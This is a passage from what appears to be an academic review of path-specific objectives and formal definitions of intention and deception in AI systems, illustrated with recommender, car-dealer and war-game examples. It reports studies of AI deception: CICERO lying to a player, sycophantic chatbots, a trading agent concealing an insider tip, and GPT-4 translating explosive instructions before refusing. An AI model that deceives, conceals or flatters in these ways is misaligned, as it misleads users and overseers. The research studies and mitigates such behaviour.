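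Whether a path counts as direct also depends on how much detail the model includes. Weinberger's *Path-Specific Effects* discusses the contraceptive pill, which lowers the risk of thrombosis by preventing pregnancy and raises it by producing a chemical in the blood. If the model leaves out the chemical, the chemical's effect appears as a direct path from the pill to thrombosis. Adding the chemical makes the same effect indirect.

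A rule can block a path without discarding all the information it carries. Suppose unfair treatment lowers women's scores on an entrance test by 5 points. In the linear case, the method in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (Chiappa and Gillam, 2018) adds the 5 points back and uses the rest of each applicant's score as it is. Nabi and Shpitser's method averages over such scores, so it loses the information they contain about each applicant. But adding the points back works only if someone has judged the effect unfair and can estimate its size.

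### Objections to labelling paths

People who agree on the graph may still disagree about how to label its paths. Chiappa and Gillam wrote that the effect of sex through department choice at Berkeley was not unfair. A year later, Chiappa and Isaac argued in *A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness* (2019) that such a path could be either fair or unfair. A college may not be responsible for which departments women apply to, but society may be if it has discouraged them from applying to others. If the college lowered admission rates in the departments that women prefer, its own part of the path would be unfair.

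A similar disagreement arises over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. When Nabi and Shpitser trained their own predictor on data about these defendants, they assumed for illustration that race may fairly influence the prediction through prior convictions. They restricted only the direct path from race, which lowered accuracy from 67.8 to 66.4 per cent. Chiappa and Isaac point out that police patrol some neighbourhoods, often poor and non-white ones, more heavily than others, so race can also influence the prediction unfairly through a defendant's arrest record. By that standard, the restricted predictor could still be discriminatory.

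Often there is no agreed causal graph to label. *Causal Humility* (2026) compares three standard causal discovery algorithms on the same income data. One finds several directed paths from sex to salary, while another leaves most of the relationships unresolved. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that observational data may not be enough to determine whether a predictor discriminates, even after the modeller has chosen the resolving variables, because two different graphs can generate identical data and the best predictor may discriminate in one but not in the other.

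Modellers may be tempted to choose paths for convenience. Nabi and Shpitser criticise an earlier proposal to remove paths from the model until the unfair effect can be estimated from the data. They call this "redefining success", because the altered model no longer represents what the modeller believes about the world. Designers of path-specific objectives could face the same temptation, since they often cannot identify the effects they need from experiments.

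Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reject the assumption behind such graphs that one can change one mechanism without changing the others. They compare sex to being Catholic. On their account, papal infallibility is part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is, rather than an effect of it, so it makes little sense to ask what effect Catholicism would have apart from that doctrine. They argue that many supposed effects of sex, such as the association of mathematics with men, are likewise part of what sex means in our society. A similar worry applies to models of influence. Trusting an adviser partly means believing what it says, so a model that holds trust fixed while belief varies may not describe any possible person. Carroll and colleagues also mention that it is hard to separate a person's preferences cleanly from their beliefs.

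Nilforoshan and colleagues object to the consequences of causal fairness constraints, including path-specific ones. They prove that these constraints almost always lead to policies that a large class of stakeholders would unanimously reject in favour of some unconstrained alternative. In their admissions example, a college could drop the constraint and get both more graduates and a more diverse class. They evaluate policies by their outcomes. Someone who can specify the outcomes they want may do better to pursue them directly, but path-specific objectives are largely meant for cases where nobody can specify them.

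Paths are also easier to label for fairness than for influence in one respect, because the effect of sex on department choice exists before anyone trains a predictor. A modeller can study that effect and then decide whether to allow it. Chiappa and Isaac set aside paths that are only partly fair, for simplicity. Paths from an agent's messages to a person's beliefs will often be only partly acceptable, because the agent may send truths or lies along them, depending on the policy it has yet to learn.

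## Intention: what the influencer is trying to bring about

When a car dealer's AI assistant tells a customer that a faulty car is in good condition, a natural objection is that the assistant is trying to make the customer believe something false. Some philosophical accounts of manipulation also require the manipulator to intend the influence. A designer might therefore try to identify which influence paths to block by asking what the system intends to bring about.

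Identifying what an AI system is trying to bring about takes a definition of intention that applies to software, and researchers have not agreed on one. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis on autonomous systems, reports that the team behind a well-known textbook called the attempt to write one "the road to hell". Older work in AI usually treated intentions as a basic part of an agent, alongside beliefs and desires. The definitions closest to path-specific objectives instead derive intention from a causal model and a utility function. They start from the idea that if someone would stop doing something once its result was guaranteed, they were doing it for that result.

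### Intending to affect a variable

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) stated this idea for structural causal models in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. They first define which variables an agent intends to affect by taking an action $a$. Their test compares $a$ with the alternatives in a reference set, while holding a group of variables at the values $a$ would have given them. If the best alternative is then at least as good as $a$, those variables account for the agent's choice. The group must also be minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it would pass the test.

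Under this definition, what an agent intends depends on the reference set. In one example, a man can take a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend, take a job with the same pay that pleases his parents, or not work. He values the money at 5, his girlfriend's admiration at 3 and his parents' happiness at 2, and working subtracts 1. He takes the job that impresses his girlfriend, for a total of 7.

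If we compare his choice with idleness, guaranteed money would raise the value of idleness to 5, guaranteed admiration would raise it to 3, and both would raise it to 8. Only both together bring it to at least 7, so he intends to earn the money and to impress his girlfriend. If we compare his choice with the other job instead, guaranteed admiration alone raises that job from 6 to 9. He then intends only to impress his girlfriend, because he would have earned the money either way.

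Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest using a default action, such as doing nothing, as the reference set, perhaps together with whatever society regards as the moral choice. They don't include every alternative because a close one can make an intended outcome look unintended. For example, a philanthropist who pays for five schools and four clinics seems to intend both. But if the alternative was to pay for two schools and five clinics, the schools alone explain the choice. They accept that people may disagree about which reference set is right.

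An agent can intend to affect a variable without intending the value it ends up with. A surgeon who removes part of a cancerous lung intends to affect whether the patient lives, but if the operation fails and the patient dies, the surgeon did not intend the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore also require that an intended outcome be possible and that no other possible outcome have a higher expected utility.

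Ward and colleagues show that this last requirement gives the wrong answer in the recommender example. Suppose users sometimes fall asleep with the app running, which gives the system its best possible outcome, but the system has no influence over when this happens. The requirement then implies that the system intends users to watch only when they are asleep, which it cannot bring about, and not when they are awake, even though it chose its policy to get awake users to watch.

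### Intentionally causing an outcome

Ward and colleagues solve this problem by attaching intention to particular outcomes in particular settings, where a setting fixes the value of every exogenous variable. An agent that follows policy $\pi$ intentionally causes the outcomes of some variables $\mathbf{O}$ in a setting $\mathbf{e}$ if it meets three conditions:

1. There is a set of variables $\mathbf{Y}$ that includes $\mathbf{O}$. Each variable in $\mathbf{Y}$ comes with a set of settings, and $\mathbf{e}$ belongs to the sets for all the variables in $\mathbf{O}$.
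2. Some reference policy $\hat\pi$ would be at least as good as $\pi$ if, in those settings, the variables in $\mathbf{Y}$ took the values that $\pi$ gives them.
3. No smaller choice of variables or settings would make $\hat\pi$ as good.

The second condition does most of the work. If $\mathbf{W}$ stands for the chosen settings, it requires that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{U} U\Big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\Big[\sum_{U} U_{\mathbf{Y}_{\pi\mid\mathbf{W}}}\Big].$$

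The left-hand side is what the agent expects from its actual policy. The right-hand side is what it would expect from the alternative if it got the outcomes in $\mathbf{Y}$ anyway.

In the first example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance and destroys Alice's car in the process. Suppose the payment is worth 100 to him, starting the fire is worth −1, and he does not care about the car (these numbers are invented). Burning the garage is then worth 99 and doing nothing is worth 0. If the payment were guaranteed, doing nothing would be worth 100, so Bob intentionally causes the payment. If only the destruction of the car were guaranteed, doing nothing would still be worth 0. Guaranteeing both outcomes would also make doing nothing worth 100, but the payment alone is enough, so the minimality condition excludes the car.

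The same condition removes settings in which the agent made no difference. Suppose that lightning burns down the garage on one night in ten, whatever Bob does. Guaranteeing the payment on the other nights is enough to make doing nothing worth 100, so guaranteeing it on lightning nights is unnecessary. Bob therefore intentionally causes the payment only on nights without lightning.

When an agent acts for several reasons, a test for intention has to consider sets of outcomes as well as single ones. Suppose Alice gives money to a charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to reduce her taxes, but would not donate for any one of these benefits alone. She also ends up on the charity's mailing list. If each benefit is worth 3 to her and the donation costs her 4, donating is worth 5. If she were guaranteed one benefit without donating, keeping the money would be worth only 3 and she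 would still donate, so a test of single outcomes would imply that she intended nothing. If she were guaranteed two, keeping the money would be worth 6 and she would keep it. Every pair of benefits is therefore a minimal set, and since each benefit belongs to at least one pair, Alice intends all three. She does not intend to join the mailing list, because that outcome belongs to no minimal set.

The definition also counts the steps towards a goal as intended. A robot that fetches coffee may have to get beans, run the machine and prevent people from switching it off. It intends each of these steps, because it could skip any that were guaranteed to happen anyway. A system that influences people usually changes someone's opinion as a step towards a click or a sale, so the definition counts that change as intended too.

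Intention depends on the agent's own model of the world. Suppose Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he gets nervous, loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. In Louis's model, the pedestrian and his uncle are different people, so he does not intentionally kill either of them. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if, according to its own model, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome.

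### Inferring intention from behaviour

An agent's beliefs and utilities are hard to identify in a trained network. Carroll and colleagues point out that language models and many reinforcement learning agents have no accessible model of the world that could be used to check a definition like this. Smolin (2026) approached beliefs indirectly in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. He asked whether one hidden quantity, inferred from a model's outputs and interpreted as its degree of belief, could predict its responses to new prompts. He concluded that it is useful to describe highly capable models as holding beliefs.

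Ward and colleagues avoid the problem with a second, behavioural definition. They represent an agent as a policy oracle, a function that takes an intervention on the environment and returns the policy the agent would then follow. The agent behaviourally intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome would change its policy. The definition again uses minimal sets of variables and settings. An observer can apply it without knowing the agent's utility function, but must know how the agent would behave if the environment were different.

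The behavioural and subjective definitions provably agree under two assumptions. The agent must be robustly optimal, meaning that it maximises expected utility under every intervention. It must also choose its policy over an alternative only when that policy has strictly higher expected utility, which rules out ties. Suppose that starting fires has no downside for Bob. If the payment were guaranteed, he would be indifferent to burning down the garage and might do it anyway. An observer who saw no change in his behaviour would wrongly conclude that he had not intended to get the payment.

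Ties also occur in the recommender example, where the system that shows only addictive content earns no more than the helpful one. This already violates the assumption about ties. If watching were guaranteed, every policy would earn 1 and the system might go on showing addictive content. If it did, the behavioural test would miss its intention.

Ward and colleagues discuss the case of CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to collect a coin. Other researchers had trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they placed a coin directly in front of the agent, it still headed for the end of the level. The agent therefore did not intend to get the coin, although that was the aim of the game. An agent trained with coins in many places did change its behaviour when the coin was in front of it, so it had intended to get the coin.

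### Tests on language models

Ward and colleagues also tried the behavioural definition on GPT-4. They gave it a prompt, added a statement that some outcome had already happened, and checked whether its reply changed meaningfully. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for help, but it recommended the aspirin once the user added that an ambulance was on its way. By the behavioural definition, GPT-4 had intended to get the user to seek medical help.

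In another demonstration, GPT-4 was instructed to make the user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit until the user said the word, and then stopped. If the user said "apple", it kept hinting, so it had not intended to make the user say that. GPT-4 was then told that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". It first got the user to say "monkey" and then moved on to "banana", which fits the idea that an agent intends the steps towards its goal.

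The last demonstration did not work as well. A user asked for an English translation of French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and GPT-4 translated them. When the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, it refused. The model behaved differently when the user's knowledge was guaranteed, so on a naive reading of the test, GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives.

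Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user mentioned C-4, which would make it like Louis, who does not recognise his uncle. Or it may have known all along, and the added sentence made it give more weight to avoiding harm than to being helpful. In that case, they say, the teaching may have been intentional. Either way, the added sentence did more than guarantee an outcome. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes a more general problem, which is that a change to the prompt can alter what a language model believes, or the model may interpret it as an instruction to play a role, and these effects are hard to tell apart from the one the experimenter wants.

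Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024) ran a larger test in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, using multiple-choice benchmarks they had built. They dropped the minimal sets and checked only whether a model's choice changed. In a typical question, a user has a headache and the model suggests a painkiller. The experimenters then add that the user has already taken one. The model scores a point for helpful intent if it now picks a different helpful option. Within each model family, larger models scored higher, and GPT-4, two Claude 3 models and the largest Llama and Mistral models came close to a perfect score.

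They also tested whether models intend to use unethical means. In one question, a user wants a better job, and the only suitable one belongs to their boss. A model counts as intending the unethical means if it suggests spreading rumours about the boss in this case but not when other jobs are available. None of the models did this consistently, though some Llama models usually chose the unethical option in both cases. That does not count as intention, because the choice did not depend on whether unethical means were needed. Ward, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that testing GPT-4 on questions it had written is circular.

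More recent experiments vary the circumstances more carefully. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) explains that a model may take a step that looks useful for its goal because it misunderstood its instructions or learned an association in training. It therefore compares matched versions of a task that differ, for example, in whether the step is useful, whether the model has permission to take it and how much is at stake.

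Shkolnikov (2026) makes a similar point in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* by imagining a system that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time, the system trades and does not admit it, although nothing in it favours concealment. To distinguish a real model from this system, he compares a false denial of a trade, which protects the model's gains, with a false admission, which brings no advantage. If the model favours only the profitable falsehood, this is evidence that the benefit of misleading someone contributes to its choice. In experiments on two families of openly available models, he found that some deceptive-looking behaviour did not come from such a mechanism. But other interventions showed that what the recipient knows can affect a model's preference for a deceptive answer.

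Simply asking a model what it intended can produce a false answer. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers inserted a word into a model's reply and then asked whether it had meant to say it. By default, the model said the word was an accident. But when they injected the corresponding concept into the model's earlier internal activity, it claimed it had meant to say the word. Its answer seems to draw on its earlier internal states, so an experimenter can make the report false by changing them.

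### The graph marks every useful route

These tests need an agent with observable behaviour, but a path-selection rule has to return edges before training. Ward and colleagues provide a graphical test that could be applied at that stage. They prove that it is sound, meaning that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome of a variable $X$ only if a directed path runs from its decision to its utility through $X$. They also prove that it is complete, meaning that wherever such a path exists, some choice of functions, probabilities and policy makes the agent intentionally cause an outcome of $X$.

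This is the same graphical test as the one for instrumental control incentives, and the reasoning behind it is much the same. A control incentive is a property of the decision problem and an intention is a property of a policy, but we can't tell them apart from the graph alone. A rule that blocked every path along which a system could intentionally influence someone would therefore block every path along which influence could earn a reward. For example, if a tutoring program earned its reward from exam results, the rule would block the path through the pupils' understanding.

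Knowing the functions and probabilities as well helps less than one might hope, as the recommender example shows. Its users prefer comedy or drama with equal probability. The table applies the definition with only one reference policy and shows which users each policy intentionally causes to watch.

| Reference policy | Helpful policy | Addictive policy |
|---|---|---|
| Show everyone the genre they dislike | All users | All users |
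| Always show comedy | Drama lovers | Drama lovers |
| The other policy in this table | Nobody | Nobody |

Always showing comedy earns 0.5. If drama lovers were guaranteed to watch, this policy would earn 1, as much as either of the others. The minimal set leaves out comedy lovers because they would have watched anyway. In the bottom row, the helpful policy already earns as much as the addictive one, so the empty set of outcomes satisfies the second condition and no larger set can be minimal. A system that shows everyone addictive content therefore intends no outcomes when compared with the helpful policy.

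The two definitions can also disagree when they use the same reference set. Suppose the set contains both the helpful policy and the policy of always showing comedy. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner compare the addictive policy with the best alternative, which is the helpful policy, so under their definition the system does not intend to affect watching. Ward and colleagues require only that some alternative meets their condition. If we judge minimality against that same alternative, always showing comedy meets the condition, so under their definition the system intentionally causes drama lovers to watch.

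None of these reference sets separates the helpful policy from the addictive one. If a designer compared the addictive policy with always showing comedy, and the helpful policy with the addictive one, only the addictive system's influence would count as intentional. But a designer would choose these mismatched comparisons only after deciding which policy to object to.

The car dealer's assistant is a more favourable case, because lying earns more than honesty. Compared with silence, an assistant that tells every customer the car is sound intentionally causes all of them to believe it, including those looking at a sound car. Compared with an honest assistant, it intentionally causes only the false beliefs, since the honest assistant would have produced the true ones anyway. A designer wants this distinction, but it depends on choosing honesty as the reference, and it identifies particular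 beliefs rather than an edge to block.

Whether an outcome counts as intended also depends on the choice of variables. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a version of the trolley problem in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a loop of track, where it will hit one person and stop. If the model has separate variables for hitting that person and for the person's death, whoever pulls the lever intends the hit but not the death. If a single variable covers both, they intend the death. Similarly, a modeller who describes a reader as "engaged" has to decide whether engagement and compulsive use are one variable or two.

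### Direct and indirect intent

Intention helps to explain what blocking achieves, although it does not determine where a designer should block. A path-specific objective leaves no path from the decision to utility through the delicate state, so by the soundness theorem an agent that pursues it cannot intentionally cause any outcome in that state. If a recommender with this objective still changes its readers' opinions, it does so as a side effect and not as a means of getting more clicks.

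The theorem applies to an agent that pursues the objective it was trained on, and the CoinRun agent did not. A designer could therefore use the behavioural definition as a check after training. In a simulation, the designer could fix the users' opinions at the values the recommender would have produced and see whether its recommendations change.

Removing intention in this sense still leaves the side effects, which the law does not always excuse. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Hal Ashton, 2021) draws on criminal law to distinguish direct intent from oblique (indirect) intent. Direct intent covers what an agent aims at, however unlikely it is to succeed, and the means it needs. An assassin who fires from very far away intends to kill. An English court found that a man who bribed a mayor to expose corruption had still intended to corrupt a public official.

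Oblique intent covers side effects the agent knows to be almost certain. The standard example is a man who puts a bomb on his own plane to collect the insurance. He knows the passengers will almost certainly die if the bomb explodes, though he does not want to kill them. In England and Wales, this kind of intent can be enough for murder.

Ashton (2021) adds oblique intent to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*. Suppose an agent takes action $a$ with the intention of causing $y$. For a chosen threshold $C$, it obliquely intends a side effect $x$ if

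$$P(x \mid do(a)) > C \quad\text{or}\quad P(x \mid y,\, do(a)) > C.$$

The second inequality covers plans that will probably fail. If the bomb has only a 1.5 per cent chance of exploding, the passengers will probably survive. But they are certain to die if the owner gets what he wants, so he obliquely intends their deaths. The formula does not include the agent's utility, which makes it easier to apply to a system whose goals nobody can state.

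Ward and colleagues define only direct intent, so on their account Bob did not intend to destroy Alice's car. He knew the fire would destroy it, so he destroyed it with oblique intent. Under Ashton's broader account of direct intent, an observer can infer that an agent aimed at a result whenever the agent could have done something less likely to cause it. Bob could have left the garage alone, so by this test he directly intended to destroy the car. The test largely removes the distinction between aims and avoidable side effects.

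The distinction between direct and oblique intention lets us classify the incentivised side effects that remain under a path-specific objective, such as the radicalisation of a reader by an article that interests them. A recommender that ignores changes in opinion does not directly intend to radicalise anyone, but it obliquely intends the radicalisation if it can predict it with near certainty.

Some harmful side effects are too unlikely to count even as obliquely intended. Suppose the article has a 2 per cent chance of radicalising each of a thousand readers, independently of the others. The recommender does not obliquely intend to radicalise any particular reader, although the article will almost certainly radicalise somebody. Criminal law treats many such risks under recklessness, the conscious taking of an unreasonable risk. Carroll and colleagues cite the philosopher Marcia Baron, who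 argues that a manipulator need only intend to achieve some aim and be reckless about how. On that view, a recommender pursuing clicks could manipulate its readers without intending, directly or obliquely, to change any particular reader's mind.

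## Deception: causing a false belief on purpose

A teacher and a swindler both intend to change what somebody thinks, but the swindler's victim ends up with a false belief. Defining deception by both intention and falsity might therefore work where intention alone did not, by letting a designer object to a lie about a faulty car but not to a true report about a sound one.

### Belief and deception in a causal game

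Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, state such a definition for structural causal games and test it in two of them. Suppose one agent, S, influences another, T. Under this definition, S has deceived T about a proposition $\phi$ when three conditions hold:

1. S brought about T's decision on purpose.
2. T believes $\phi$ although it is false.
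3. S itself does not believe $\phi$.

As in the previous section, "on purpose" means that if T's decision were guaranteed, some alternative policy would be at least as good for S.

Belief is also defined by behaviour. An agent believes $\phi$ if it acts as though it had observed that $\phi$ is true, and would have acted differently had it observed that $\phi$ is false. A customer who buys a car believes it is sound if they would also have bought it after seeing a clean inspection report, but not after seeing a bad one. If they would have bought it either way, their behaviour reveals no belief about its condition. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) calls this attitude acceptance, since it involves no claim about what goes on in an AI system's mind.

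### The war game

In the first game, an army S is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak. It knows its own strength and either defends or retreats. Its opponent T sees what S does, but not how strong S is, and decides whether to attack. T earns 1 for attacking a weak army or leaving a strong one alone, and 0 otherwise. S earns 2 if T does not attack, plus 1 if it defends when strong or retreats when weak.

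Suppose T attacks only armies that retreat. An honest army earns 3 by defending when strong and 1 by retreating when weak, so it averages 2.8. An army that always defends earns 3 when strong and 2 when weak, so it averages 2.9. T has no reason to start attacking armies that defend, because nine in ten of them are strong. Always defending and T's policy therefore form a Nash equilibrium.

When a weak army defends, T falsely believes that the army is strong. T doesn't attack, just as it wouldn't if it had observed that the army was strong. If T had observed that the army was weak, it would have attacked. S also intends this result, relative to honesty as the reference policy, because if T were guaranteed not to attack, honesty would earn S 3 and S would prefer it.

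S meets the third condition, which requires only that S does not believe the false proposition. S observes its own strength directly, but it defends whether or not it is strong, so by the behavioural test it has no belief about its strength. An agent that says the same thing whatever the facts are will always meet this condition.

To train an honest army, Sahbane and colleagues use a path-specific objective that cuts the edge from S's decision to T's. S can then no longer affect whether T attacks, so it can gain only the 1 point for doing what its type prefers. The table is based on the assumption that T, seeing nothing, decides based on the odds and does not attack.

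| Policy of S | Utility of S in the real game | Utility of S with the edge cut | Utility of T in the real game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defend | 2.9 | 2.9 | 0.9 |
| Honest | 2.8 | 3 | 1 |

The honest policy is now optimal in training. In the real game, where T can still see what S does, it lowers S's payoff by 0.1 and raises T's by the same amount.

This good result depends on the army's own preferences. Suppose that even a weak army earned its extra point by defending. With the edge cut, S would always defend to earn that point, and T would form the same false belief as before. S would not be deceiving T under the definition, though, because it would no longer intend to influence T.

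### A game in which all the reward depends on influence

In the second game, the variable $X$ is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and $Y$ is 1 one time in ten and otherwise 0. S sees both and reports a number. T sees only the report and tries to bet on the value of $X$. S gains 1 when T is right, but when $Y = 1$, S gains 2 if T bets on the next number up from $X$, with 0 following 2. These amounts are invented.

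An honest S reports $X$ every time and earns 1. If S instead reports the next number up whenever $Y = 1$, it earns $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 2 = 1.1$ on average. T should still trust the report, because following it wins nine bets in ten, compared with one in three for guessing.

In this game, cutting the edge from S's report to T's bet removes S's incentive to lie, but it also removes every other incentive S had. T has to guess, so S gets the same average reward whatever it reports. All policies are optimal, and the agents learn nothing. The army, by contrast, had a reason to act honestly that did not depend on T.

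Sahbane and colleagues compare this method with shielding, in which a monitor replaces unsafe choices with safe ones. Their shield checks whole policies during training, starting from a reference policy known to be safe. When training finds a better policy, the program checks whether S would deceive T, compared with the reference, in every possible setting of the game. If S would not deceive T in any setting, the new policy becomes the reference. Otherwise the program rejects it.

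Training without shielding or path-blocking produced the deceptive policy in both games. Shielding led to the best honest policy in both, but path-blocking did so only in the war game.

Sahbane and colleagues describe the experiment as a proof of concept. Each game has a single step, T's policy is fixed, and anyone could work out the best policies without training. Checking every setting may be impossible in a larger game, so they suggest checking a sample. The method also needs a safe policy to start from, and they do not know whether it would reliably reach a good policy. Someone also has to give the program the proposition $\phi$ and a model in which its truth is known. That is easy when $\phi$ concerns the value of $X$, but harder in a case like a salesman's, where the false beliefs could be about many different things.

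### Why falsity does not pick out an edge

Shielding does better because it evaluates policies, which, unlike edges, can be deceptive. Whether a belief is false depends on the world, so the same message can be true on one occasion and false on another. The report "2" reaches T by the same edge whether $X$ is 2 or 1, as with the car dealer's assistant. Blocking edges between the speaker and the recipient therefore can't stop the false messages without also stopping the true ones.

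A designer could try blocking a different edge in the graph. In the second game, S lies only when $Y = 1$, so hiding $Y$ from S would make honesty optimal. Telling the truth would still earn 1, while always naming the next number up would earn only 0.2. But this works because S needs $Y$ only to know when it would gain by lying. The car dealer's assistant gains by lying when a car is faulty, but it also needs to know whether the car is faulty to tell the truth.

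### True statements that mislead

The definition places no condition on what S says, so S can deceive T without saying anything false. Suppose the assistant tells a customer that a mechanic inspected the car last week, but not that the mechanic found a cracked gearbox. If the customer concludes that the car is sound and buys it, the assistant has deceived them. Starace and colleagues also read the definition this way. They cite an experiment in which language models phrased legislation to change how people would interpret it while keeping it literally accurate.

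In *Lying and Deception in Games*, the economist Sobel (2019) distinguishes lying, which depends on the accepted meaning of the words, from deception, which depends on how the audience interprets them. On his account, a message is deceptive if it leaves the recipient's beliefs farther from the truth than some other available message would have. He does not include harm in the definition.

Bertomeu and Cheynel (2026), in *Truth and Deception*, work out what happens when a speaker pays separate penalties for lying and for deceiving. The speaker knows $s$ about some quantity $\theta$, but the literal language would have them report $s + x$, where $x$ is noise. For example, $s$ might be a job applicant's ability and $s + x$ their exam grades. The speaker chooses a report $r$, the recipient forms an estimate $P(r)$, and the speaker's utility is

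$$P(r) \;-\; \frac{c}{2}\,(r - s - x)^2 \;-\; \frac{e}{2}\,\big(P(r) - \mathbb{E}[\theta \mid s]\big)^2 .$$

The first term means that the speaker wants a high estimate. The second penalises departures from the literal report, and the third penalises estimates that differ from what the speaker believes.

Suppose the speaker knows $\theta$ exactly, $\theta$ and the noise each have variance 1, the noise has mean 0, and $c = 1$. Without a penalty for deception ($e = 0$), the speaker reports $s + x + 0.5$. The recipient expects the 0.5 exaggeration and corrects for it, but cannot remove the noise. With $e = 1$, the report is about $1.17s + 0.72x + 0.62$. The speaker now exaggerates more but passes on relatively less noise, and the variance of $\theta$ given the report falls from 0.5 to 0.28. The penalty for deception thus makes the speaker less literal but more informative. Raising the penalty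 for lying has the opposite effect.

In the case without a deception penalty, a speaker who stopped exaggerating would mislead the recipient, because the recipient would still subtract the usual 0.5. The recipient's estimate would be 0.25 lower than if the speaker had exaggerated as expected.

### Influence the recipient expects

In this model, an exaggeration does not deceive a recipient who has already allowed for it. This raises a doubt about whether S deceives T in the war game, where T can work out that S always defends. T thinks S is strong with probability 0.9 both before and after seeing it defend, and simply acts on the more likely case. If S were strong just 51 per cent of the time, it would still benefit from always defending, and T would still not attack. Under the behavioural definition, T would then believe that S is strong, even though T would know that S was nearly as likely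 to be weak.

*Maybe Lying Can't Exist*, an essay on signalling, raises the same problem with a predator that copies its prey's mating signal. Once mates and predators are equally likely to send the signal, it is no longer evidence for either, so it does not move the prey's beliefs in the wrong direction. According to the essay, some authors conclude that the signal is no longer deceptive, to keep their formal definition tidy.

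Under Sobel's comparison, the weak army does deceive T by defending. Retreating would have shown T that the army was weak, so defending leaves T farther from the truth than retreating would have, even though T learns nothing from the signal. This seems the better answer, since the army defended to keep T from finding out. But the classification depends on which alternatives the army should have considered, and someone still has to decide that.

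### Silence and honest mistakes

Now suppose that customers assume a car is sound unless they hear otherwise. An assistant that keeps quiet about a cracked gearbox then deceives the customer, because telling them would have lost the sale. If a path-specific objective uses silence as its default, it counts a sale for every car, whatever the assistant says. The assistant then has no reason to hide or mention the fault, and silence leaves the customer with a false belief.

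The definition also covers some false beliefs that S did nothing to create, since it requires S to cause T's decision but doesn't require S to cause T's belief. Suppose a customer has misread an old brochure and thinks a car has airbags. They would not buy the car without that belief. The assistant knows there are no airbags, and finally persuades the customer to buy by truthfully telling them that the price has dropped. All three conditions hold, yet there is no path from the assistant to the false belief for a designer to block. The traditional definition of deception requires causing a false belief, but some philosophers also count allowing a person to keep one, as *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) recounts.

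The definition excludes honest mistakes. If a broken sensor leads the assistant to believe that a faulty car is sound, the assistant does not deceive the customer by saying that the car is sound. Starace and colleagues use the same condition to distinguish deception from persuasion, in which the speaker also acts as though the claim is true.

Excusing sincere false statements could be too generous to a trained system. Training that rewards sales might favour an assistant that believes every car is good, if that belief helps it sell more cars. The assistant would be sincere, so it would not be deceiving anyone under the definition, but its customers would be just as likely to buy a faulty car as if it had lied.

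### Definitions that do without intention

Several researchers leave intention out of their definitions, mainly because there is no agreement on whether AI systems have intentions. In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. Under this definition, a system can deceive without aiming to produce false beliefs, or having any goals at all, if the false beliefs follow a regular pattern and help bring about something the system was trained to achieve.

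One of their examples is CICERO, which Meta built to play the board game *Diplomacy*. After being down for ten minutes, it told another player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. Their other examples include chatbots that agree with whatever the user thinks and language models that repeat common misconceptions. Repeating a misconception would often not count as deception under the causal-game definition, because a model can do so without trying to influence anyone's decision.

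Other definitions come from the study of animal signals. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) defines a signal as deceptive if it means something untrue and the sender benefits when the receiver acts on that meaning. For a language model, the benefit is progress towards the goal given in its prompt.

*AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025) also requires that the receiver act rationally on a belief and that this action at least potentially benefit the sender. But its third condition compares the receiver's belief with the sender's belief rather than with the facts, so the definitions disagree when the sender is mistaken about the facts. Each case in the table involves the car dealer's assistant and leads to a sale.

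| Case | Causal-game definition | Park and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| It misleads the customer with a true statement | Deception | Deception, if it does so regularly | Deception |
| It wrongly thinks the car is sound, and says so | Not deception | Deception, if such errors regularly help sales | Not deception |
| It wrongly thinks the car is faulty, but calls it sound | Not deception | Not deception | Deception |

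The third case is awkward for the causal-game definition. The assistant tried to deceive the customer and failed only because it was wrong about the car. A designer would still want to discourage the attempt.

Leaving out intention makes it harder to separate deception from ordinary errors that happen to benefit the system. Suppose a chatbot invents a reference and the user is impressed. Chen and colleagues treat this as deception only if the behaviour becomes more likely as its benefit grows, recurs in similar situations, and changes what the receiver believes and does. The first test is close to the behavioural test for intention, since both depend on whether the system would act differently if it had less to gain.

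Shkolnikov argues that the definition used by Park and colleagues is useful for classifying risks but too coarse to explain why a model made a false statement. He tested one possible explanation by varying what the recipient already knew. A simulated trading agent had received a tip about a merger, and a manager asked whether it had known about the merger in advance. In one version, the manager already knew about the tip, so a false answer could not mislead her. With no money at stake, one model's preference for concealing the tip was 33 percentage points higher when the manager did not know about it than when she did, and another model's was 13 points higher. But the effect depended heavily on wording, and it shrank to 8 points and 1 point when the questions were phrased negatively.

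The choice between these definitions matters little to a designer deciding which edges to block, because they all involve the same links between message, belief, decision and benefit.

### Measuring deception in language models

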